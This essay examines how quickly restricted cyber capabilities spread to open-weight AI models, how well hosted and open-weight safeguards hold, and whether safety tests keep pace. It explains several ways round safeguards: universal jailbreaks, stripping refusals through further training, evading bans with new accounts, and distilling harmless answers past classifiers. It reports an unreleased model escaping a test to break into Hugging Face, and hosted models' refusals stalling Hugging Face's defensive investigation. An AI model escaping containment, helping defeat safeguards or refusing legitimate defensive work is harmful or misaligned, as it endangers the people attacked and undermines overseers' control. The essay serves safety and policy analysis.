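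Restricted cyber capabilities seem to have spread a little faster than Anthropic predicted in June, when it expected this to take 6 to 12 months. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar in capability to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". But they were writing for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and in October GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index. Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence, because in AISI's tests it matched Mythos 5, which is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview. Its weights were released seven months after Mythos Preview and five months after Mythos 5.

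### Why the figures differ

The estimates disagree partly because they measure the lag up to different dates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on a general index. Measured on 3 December, the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. Epoch's cyber figure also includes time after release, because it counts back from October. Counting back from GLM-5.3's launch in mid-August instead would give about four to five months, well within AISI's range. The lag at release is the better estimate of L, because later measurements include time when attackers could already use the open-weight model.

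The choice of tests can make a larger difference. On a set of 17 benchmarks of various abilities in 2026, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, whose questions are largely secret. Public tests may understate the lag because some developers probably train on the questions or very similar ones, deliberately or not, which inflates their models' scores. Private tests may overstate it, because evaluators who want to protect their questions often run open-weight models through outside services, and a badly configured service makes a model perform worse. AISI also used outside services, but it thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up to get the best out of them.

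Old tests can also make the gap seem to close when it has not. Once the best hosted models solve nearly every task in a test, they can barely improve their scores, so open-weight models catch up on that test even if hosted models have moved further ahead elsewhere. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that it is a mistake to compare models from different years on a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is the product of a particular era. AISI's narrow tasks are nearing this limit, as Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones on every attempt.

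Comparisons between individual models are also imprecise. On Epoch's general index, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored about 152, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159. That interval contains the scores of GPT-5, which was eight months older, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. An average over several models is steadier, but a one-month difference between two studies' estimates may be noise.

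Most of these measurements start when a hosted model is released, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The full lag would then be longer than the measured one. Defenders gain nothing from the extra months if nobody outside the company knows about the private model, because the hidden period then adds as much to R, the time it takes to recognise the threat, as to L.

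### From months to ability

The lag in months determines how long defenders have before an ability spreads. Defenders who rely on keeping a better model than the attackers also need to know how much weaker open-weight models are in the meantime, which the lag alone doesn't show. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months means that the best hosted models can complete tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as the best open-weight models can.

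Estimates of *d* vary. Lyptus found that the time horizon for cyber tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, based on tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, reported in November 2026 a doubling time of about 3.6 months for mostly software tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

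| Estimate | Doubling time | Ratio of task lengths at a 4-month lag | Ratio at a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, cyber tasks | 5.7 months | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| AISI, cyber tasks | 4.7 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| METR, largely software tasks | 3.6 months | 2.2 | 3.8 |

If an open-weight model can handle tasks that take an expert three hours, the best hosted model can therefore handle tasks that take about 5 to 11.5 hours. The doubling times are uncertain. AISI's estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, but only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and most of the task lengths are experts' estimates rather than measured times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend, and AISI could not tell whether that was a single jump or the start of faster growth.

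A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every 8 months. At that rate, the earlier lag of 6 to 10 months means frontier models could complete tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open-weight models could. With AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, the newer lag of 4 to 7 months gives a ratio of 1.8 to 2.8. On those figures, open-weight models matched earlier frontier models sooner but were no closer to the current frontier, because it was advancing faster. If task lengths were already doubling every 4.7 months throughout 2025, as the later estimate implies, the earlier ratio was 2.4 to 4.4 and the gap did shrink.

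A twofold gap can decide whether an attack succeeds. On The Last Ones, the newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while GLM-5.2 stalled partway through. But attackers can sometimes make up for a weaker model by spending more on tokens. Lyptus found that raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of the tasks it could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That 3.4-fold increase is as large as most of the gaps in the table. An open-weight model might not gain as much, since GLM-5.2 stalled on the simulated network even with a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI has also found that newer models benefit most from larger budgets, which would favour whoever has the latest model.

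### Whether the lag will grow

Past trends don't show clearly whether the lag between open and closed models is shrinking. By AISI's measure, the lag in cyber ability shortened between 2025 and 2026, while by Epoch's, the general lag lengthened by a month. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which fits trends to METR's data, estimates the lag at about 4.4 months. It also finds that the length of tasks models can complete doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, the lag would disappear in about eleven months.

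Such extrapolations have a poor record. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend of one general index and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's count on a related index stood at 93 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The lag could grow because Chinese companies, which publish the strongest open-weight models, are short of computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. US chip export rules are meant to preserve this advantage. The leading companies can use the extra capacity to train larger models and run more experiments. Pilz and colleagues expect growing investment in such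 work to widen the gap.

The chip shortage has so far not stopped Chinese developers from following within months, and Kimi K2.5 suggests that they can do so with much less computing power. Companies elsewhere also publish weights. Amazon, which has no comparable shortage, released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026, and by Raschka's count it was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December. If every Chinese developer had kept its models private, the lag on that index would have been at most six months instead of three. A chip shortage in China could therefore lengthen the delay, but it would not keep an ability restricted for long if a well-supplied company elsewhere chose to publish a model that had it.

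AI-assisted research could have a larger effect. Pilz and colleagues suggested in 2023 that if models became good enough to help improve chips and algorithms, the leaders could put more and better automated researchers to work than anyone else. This seems to have begun. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

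If the leaders speed up and the followers don't, the lag grows steadily. For example, if task lengths doubled every 3.6 months for hosted models but every 5.7 months for open-weight ones, the open-weight models would make only 63% (3.6/5.7) as much progress each month, and the lag would grow by about 11 days a month. A lag of five months would become more than nine within a year. But followers can also use AI in their research, including the hosted models that the leaders sell, and can distil those models' outputs. The lag would grow this quickly only if most of the speed-up came from models or methods that the leaders keep to themselves.

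## Safeguards built into models and services

Until an open-weight model catches up, an attacker who wants the newest abilities has to get them from a hosted model, whose safeguards determine how hard this is. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, which Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues wrote for the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, sorts five safeguards that developers use into three levels. At the model level, developers filter the training data and then train the model further to behave safely. At the service level, they monitor use and control access. At the governance level, they test the model before release, which helps them choose and adjust the other four safeguards.

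Filtering the training data and further training both shape the weights, so every copy of the model keeps their effects. Monitoring and access control run on the provider's computers, so they don't apply to a copy on someone else's machine.

### Safeguards inside the model

A developer can filter training data by removing documents on a dangerous subject so that the model never learns it. This stops people who depend on the model for that knowledge, even if they find a way to get around its refusals. But to provide the knowledge to a vaccine researcher, the developer would have to train a second model, whereas it can switch off a classifier for a trusted customer.

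Filtering probably works better against biological threats than against hacking. A filter can remove facts about particular pathogens, but hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have. Models can also learn to hack by practising, as Axios reported of GLM-5.3.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests stops casual misuse and adds little to the cost of running the model. But *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a survey of methods, describes such training as fragile because fairly simple changes to a request can get around it. Some researchers therefore use "safety pretraining", in which they filter web text, rewrite unsafe passages in a safer context, and include examples that teach the model why a refusal is right. Stricter refusals also turn away legitimate users whose requests resemble harmful ones. If a model's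 weights are published, other people can remove its refusals through further training.

### Safeguards around the service

A classifier can catch harmful requests and answers that refusal training misses, and the developer can update it without retraining the model. It uses computing power, however, and makes mistakes. If, for example, one request in 100,000 were harmful and the classifier wrongly blocked one harmless request in 1,000, it would block about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one, even if it caught every harmful request.

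Safeguards now need less computing power. Anthropic and Google DeepMind start with a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, and use a more demanding classifier only as a later step. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, reports that probes need orders of magnitude less computing power than classifiers built on language models.

Users often cannot tell why a classifier has blocked their request. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how providers govern deployed models, found in May that Anthropic had not published a full list of the categories it blocks or documented a way to appeal. Google lets its cloud customers adjust filters for four kinds of content, including harassment and "dangerous content", but does not disclose how its classifiers work.

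An attacker whose request fails can try again, so developers also watch accounts over time and ban those that look malicious. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If each attempt is independent, the success rate per attempt is 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or 6.7%. With unlimited attempts, such an attacker would almost certainly succeed.

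Bans limit the number of attempts. If *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *b* is the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban, the chance of succeeding before the ban is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

With *s* at 6.7%, the results are:

| Chance of a ban after each failed attempt | Chance of success with one account | Chance of success with five accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 99% |
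| 20% | 26% | 78% |
| 50% | 13% | 49% |

Bans therefore do little unless something stops the attacker from opening new accounts. They also depend on detecting the misuse, which is hard in cybersecurity. In the break-ins Uren described, the two hosted models together flagged only ten policy breaches in more than 1,000 sessions.

A banned user can also go elsewhere. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, writes that state-sponsored hackers banned by developers moved to models on their own machines, but it gives no source.

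Identity checks make it harder to open new accounts and let a developer give some users access to capabilities that others don't get. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most cyber-capable models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Project Glasswing was a stricter tier. Tiers help when a request looks the same whoever sends it, because a hospital's security team can get an answer that a stranger cannot. But vetting takes time, and small organisations with no track record may fail it.

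Developers stack these layers so that one can catch what another misses. This works best when the layers fail independently. Three independent layers that each miss 20% of harmful requests would together miss only 0.8% (0.2³). In practice, layers often fail together. A criminal's request that reads like authorised security testing may get past the model, the classifier and a human reviewer for the same reason. If 5% of harmful requests are that well disguised, the system will miss at least 5%, however many such layers it has. Identity checks help partly because they examine the person rather than the text, so the same disguise does not defeat them.

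None of these layers remains effective once a developer publishes a model's weights. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Axios reported that the company acknowledged it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model once the weights were released.

### The effort needed to defeat hosted safeguards

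AISI measures how strong safeguards are by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model comply with a wide range of harmful requests. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of safeguards, including better training and real-time monitoring, and to more work by companies to find and fix jailbreaks.

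Attacks on the improved system took experts more effort to find, but once found, they worked about as well as the attacks on the other system. AISI's universal jailbreaks extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Seven hours of expert work would hardly deter an intelligence service or an organised criminal group. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. But novices can use jailbreaks that others publish, and the 10-minute result relied on a weakness that was already public. Protecting a hosted model from novices therefore also depends on how quickly the developer fixes known jailbreaks.

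Results from two systems do not establish a trend, and biological misuse is among the most heavily defended categories. AISI got past safeguards much more easily in other categories, and sometimes a model answered a harmful request without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. AISI concludes that safeguards are strong mainly where companies have invested in them.

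AISI's figures cover models released up to October 2025, but later tests by other groups also found large differences between developers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks when it tested xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. By contrast, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the non-profit SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on it. These results are not directly comparable with AISI's, because FAR.AI counted jailbreaks and SaferAI's result concerns plain requests. But they suggest that an attacker in 2026 could still do much better by choosing a different company's model.

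### Safeguards for open-weight models

SaferAI set GLM-5.2 offensive-cyber and dual-use-biology tasks as well, and the model refused none of them. Z.ai had published no safety framework for it.

A model's abilities limit the harm it can do, even if it never refuses a request. In July, the American and British government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. On none of them did it achieve the most severe result, which is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest proprietary models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. This limit was temporary, as Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges four months later.

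Stronger refusals would have made little difference to a determined user. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and stripped the protections from every one. Modified versions circulate, so other people don't have to do this work themselves. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, included some in the pilot of a benchmark covering the major closed and open-weight models. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the counter-terrorism centre at West Point, reports that the modified models had almost no guardrails. Unmodified models can also do badly. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed Tech Against Terrorism's safety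 test.

Researchers have tried to build refusals that are harder to remove. One method, known as tamper-resistant safeguards, is meant to keep a model's behaviour intact through hundreds of rounds of hostile further training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 conference paper, cautions against relying on such methods in their current state, arguing that they are very difficult to test properly and can easily look more durable than they are. A developer's tests cover only the attacks it tried, and people can invent new ones after the model is released.

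Data filtering avoids part of this problem because it leaves less for an attacker to unlock. In the most prominent study, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

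Filtering leaves a large gap in protection. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay on safeguards for these models, cites the study's finding that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied by, for example, a search tool. An attacker would first have to find the right documents, which takes some of the expertise that an unfiltered model would have provided. Filtering may therefore be a considerable obstacle for a novice but hardly hinder a trained biologist.

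By January 2026, researchers had found that removing individual tokens from training data worked better than removing whole documents. This matters because a textbook may contain one dangerous passage among hundreds of useful ones. AISI still regards the evidence for filtering as early and does not know how targeted or effective filtering can be in practice. The largest open-weight models have about 150 times as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance*, and a larger model might infer more of the missing knowledge from related science.

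Even a perfect filter prevents misuse only of the models whose developers use it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI in several jurisdictions, found large differences in developers' safety practices and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model.

### Whether a released model becomes easier to misuse

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, argued in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that safeguards must grow along with the technology. The provider of a hosted model can update its classifiers whenever someone finds a way past them, but copies of an open-weight model keep the safeguards they had on release day. Some critics of open release go further and say such a model becomes easier to misuse each year.

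There is good evidence that people learn to get more out of the same model weights. Much of a model's practical ability comes from its scaffold, the software around it that gives it tools and organises its work. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, and its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate at about 13% of the token cost of an unoptimised one. An attacker could similarly improve the scaffold for a downloaded model long after its release.

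New hosted models can also make open-weight models more capable of harm. According to the January digest, researchers trained open-weight models on harmless answers from safeguarded frontier models and closed up to 71% of the gap in harmful ability. Because each answer is harmless, a classifier that judges answers separately has no basis for blocking any of them. The hosted model's safeguards can therefore all work as intended without stopping its abilities from spreading.

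But these gains have limits. On SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, the advantage of the best scaffolds over a minimal one was largest in late 2024 and appeared to be shrinking when AISI wrote. An old model may also become less useful to attackers as defenders fix the flaws it can find. Attackers can also switch to a new open-weight model every few months, so few will spend long improving last year's.

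Better tools and further training can make an existing model more capable, but these gains add less to the danger than the arrival of better models does. They matter most where release decisions rely on a safety test. A model that falls just short of a dangerous threshold may later cross it, so the test should leave a margin for such gains.

### What refusals cost defenders

Defenders often need the same help as attackers. They have to take malicious programs apart, work out how an intruder got in and check whether a flaw is exploitable. Bengio and colleagues warn that it is hard to restrict harmful cyber uses without also slowing the development of defensive tools.

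Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026. According to Cisco Talos, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test in which its guardrails were deliberately turned off and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual hosted model, the model refused. Axios likewise reports that, by Hugging Face's account, the guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests for help. The company finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, the model that refused nothing in SaferAI's test.

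Talos says the switch delayed the response, and that Hugging Face could switch at short notice because its business is hosting open-weight models, while most organisations could not. Talos calls this kind of obstruction a "safety penalty" and argues that attackers avoid it because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. It advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep a less restricted one in reserve. They could run it themselves, rent capacity from a provider that adds no filters, or share a model with other organisations in their industry.

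This single well-documented incident does not show how often refusals obstruct defenders or how much damage the delay caused. Cisco also has an interest in the matter because it publishes its own open-weight security models. But the argument about timing is sound. A refusal keeps something valuable from an attacker while hosted models are far ahead, but mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules once an open-weight model can do the same job. Talos thinks the trade-off was worthwhile until a few months before it wrote.

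Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues more broadly for openness, saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, pointing out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot, so giving both the same model does not help them equally.

Tiered access could remove much of the penalty without publishing anything. A developer could verify incident responders and relax the classifiers for them. Verification would have to happen before an emergency, because a company in the middle of a break-in cannot wait for approval. This would leave out defenders who do not expect to need access.

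### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and look for the causes. In October 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues applied this method to terrorism in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center. They examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and end with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

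In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper defined a major event as one that kills or seriously hurts more than 50 people, or causes losses above $1 billion. Some frontier AI laws use similar thresholds. Casper expects the attackers in such an event to use either a closed frontier model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

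That prediction covers most of the world's models, but not a well-guarded hosted model. If it is right, the two most important decisions for developers are how much to invest in safeguards for a hosted model and whether to publish the weights of a capable one. AISI found that safeguards were stronger where companies put in more effort, which supports the emphasis on investment. Developers cannot take back published weights, although safeguards outside the model, such as screening DNA orders, would still apply to terrorists who had a copy.

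Sites and services that distribute models can remove versions that have been modified to stop refusing harmful requests. This would hinder people who can download a model but not modify it, though it would not stop a skilled group that can make the modification itself.

*Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, has integrated AI into combat and daily operations. Juelich, a co-author of the pre-mortem, expects other groups to follow. This use of AI is far from an attack on the scale that the pre-mortem considers, but it means that such groups would already have some experience with AI when a more capable model became available to them.

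## Whether safety tests keep pace with models

Developers and some laws rely on dangerous-capability evaluations. Each evaluation shows what one model could do on one date, with the tools and budget the testers gave it. Models, tools and budgets can all change within months, so critics of oversight doubt that the tests can keep up.

### What a test establishes

If a model succeeds in a test, it has the ability. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, and the early version that AISI tested did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. Ten straight failures rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, testers who make ten attempts have a 60% chance of seeing no success, but an attacker who makes 50 has a 92% chance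 of succeeding at least once, unless a failed attempt alerts the target.

Ten attempts are also too few for close comparisons. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the early version, but two equally good versions would differ by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time.

An average success rate can hide how dependable a model is on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker with many possible targets can pick the ones the model handles reliably,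 so an average of 50% may understate the danger.

Tests can also overstate the danger. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score most of the results. Real work is messier, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those figures come from research rather than hacking, but an intruder in a defended network also has to deal with incomplete information and people who react. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes the results harder to interpret.

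### Why a pass does not last

Testers may find no dangerous ability in a model. That result can become wrong even if nobody releases a new model, because users can find ways to do more with the old one.

The easiest way to bring out more of a model's ability in a test is to let it use more tokens. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon for cyber tasks rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 with five times as many tokens. A developer that set its limit at five hours would have passed the model with the fewer tokens and failed it with more. The Decoder reported that the researchers took the result as a sign that they were still underestimating progress.

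Some of that gain may not have come from the extra tokens. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. This could only raise the score, so a second try would have raised it somewhat even without more tokens. But attackers can also try again, so the higher figure is the better guide to what they could do.

Larger token budgets are also affordable. In AISI's tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A criminal who expects to make thousands of dollars from a break-in could pay for many such runs. AISI points out that any estimate of a model's time horizon depends on the token budget testers allow.

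Better tools can make as much difference as a larger budget. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study that gave novices and more technical users up to eight hours to solve hacking exercises with advice from chatbots, using frontier models from August 2025. Both groups found the harder exercises very difficult. By the time RAND published the work, people with no cyber expertise could solve all of them with AI agents, which carry out the steps themselves. RAND says these agents are accessible to anyone who can install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The models had also improved, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools, but the original result understated what novices could do by the time it was published.

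RAND's experience also shows that studies with human participants can be too slow. They test how much a model helps a person, which is the most relevant question about misuse, but recruiting participants, supervising them and analysing their work can take months. If this takes longer than the diffusion lag, open-weight models may have the ability being tested before the study is finished.

Further training can also make a model fail a safety test it once passed. The provider of a hosted model can then tighten its safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot.

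### Running out of hard tests

Testers need new benchmarks once the best models solve nearly every task in the old ones. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, spoke of "a crisis in benchmarking" in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. When every model scores 95%, he suspects that companies train on the questions. Cisco built its own benchmark for its security models because it had no better way to measure them.

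Harder tests need scarce material. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that the company would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where each costs $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. At those prices, the flaws for a test with 41 tasks, the number in ExploitBench, would cost about $2 million to $4 million. By comparison, a thousand test runs would cost about $10,000 at AISI's average cost per run.

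Such a test would also be hard to reuse. If the evaluators report the flaws so that vendors can fix them, the details may become public and end up in the next model's training data. Keeping the flaws secret would preserve the test but leave the software's users exposed.

Some outside testers told Axios that companies now give them days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation. It runs each task six times, often has to restart runs when the software breaks, and then has people check suspicious runs for cheating. In the summer of 2026, it still had not published a time horizon for several notable models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

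Even a test suite with many new tasks may soon become inadequate for measuring the latest models. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the organisation's suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Little more than three months later, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

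METR then built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on these tasks. It also finds that models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempt METR's coding and optimisation tasks. This makes time horizons harder to use as a measure, because the time a person needs is harder to establish for tasks that few people can finish, and is less useful for assessing a model that does them better than people.

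METR also added tasks that require judgement, which a program cannot easily score. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models assessed philosophical arguments less well than people did. These tasks concern research, but a long attack also requires judgement, such as deciding which system to enter next or when to stop to avoid discovery. If testers measure only the parts a program can check, they learn little about whether a model can carry out the whole attack.

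The numbers that METR does obtain need careful reading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human times instead, which METR treats as exact although some are based on a few attempts or a guess. An error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's data may therefore show how fast models improve more accurately than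 how capable they are. However, ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

### Testing earlier, with a margin

Some evaluators want outsiders to test models during training instead of just before release. According to Axios, they mainly worry that a misaligned model could do harm inside the company developing it. Earlier tests would also help against misuse, because thieves can steal a model's weights before its release and defenders need as much notice as possible. But a test halfway through training cannot show what the finished model will do, so developers have to repeat it.

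Developers can allow for progress between tests, and for errors in the tests, by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete cyberattack tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and that it tests every two months. If task lengths double every 4.7 months, AISI's estimate for cyber tasks, they grow by a factor of 2^(2/4.7), or about 1.34, between tests. The measured horizon may also be too low by a factor of 2.3, and a larger budget may raise it by a factor of 3.4, as in the Lyptus study. Multiplying the three factors gives a margin of about 10.5, so the developer would have to act when it measures a horizon of just under 4 hours.

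A margin this wide can lead a developer to restrict harmless models. On the same trend, models take about 16 months to go from 4 hours to 40. If the test was accurate and nobody would have used a larger budget, the developer would restrict its models for more than a year before they became dangerous. It could avoid much of this by testing with the larger budget from the start. The margin would then be about 3.1 and the trigger 13 hours, so an accurate test would lead to restrictions less than eight months early.

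Forecasts can extend the warning further. A time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 100 hours in mid-June 2027. If the 27 hours were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date would move by only 4.3 months either way, because exponential growth soon makes up the difference. That is precise enough for a government to know it should start preparing, but less useful for choosing the month in which to impose a restriction, because the shortest recent diffusion lags are also about 4.3 months.

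Experts also revise such forecasts sharply. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member abandoned a forecast within months of making it. With ten months of 2026 left, the staff member thought it "no longer very plausible" that AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. METR's November figure was up to 27 hours, only slightly above 24. The staff member also doubted that colleagues could build software tasks hard enough to measure models for the rest of the year, but METR did extend its measurements.

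A sudden leap is harder to anticipate. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend for building working attacks. A government that relied on that trend would have expected such a model in November 2026 instead of April, an error as long as the diffusion lag. People can use forecasts to decide what to prepare for, but forecasts cannot replace tests of the models developers are building.

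### Assessors inside companies

Outside testers depend on the access companies choose to give them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because this access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan attributes short testing periods and limited connections to that dependence.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 GovAI paper by Jacob Charnock, Sophie Williams and colleagues, proposes placing assessors inside AI companies. It argues that this allows deeper and more flexible assessment of risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. Several misuse risks are of this kind. An outsider who can only send requests to a model can learn whether it refuses them, but not how well the company guards the model's weights or how quickly its staff act on a suspicious account. An embedded assessor could also follow a model through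 training instead of starting a few days before its release.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast unreleased models were improving, which nobody could have measured from outside the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence.

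Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see, and METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing all of it might have helped competitors catch up and so shortened the diffusion lag. A government agency could resolve part of this conflict by examining the full evidence in confidence.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

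Companies can also change what they do when tests are inconclusive. A company that waits for proof of a dangerous ability will act late if the tests are too easy or too small. In August 2026, OpenAI instead acted because it could not rule out such an ability.

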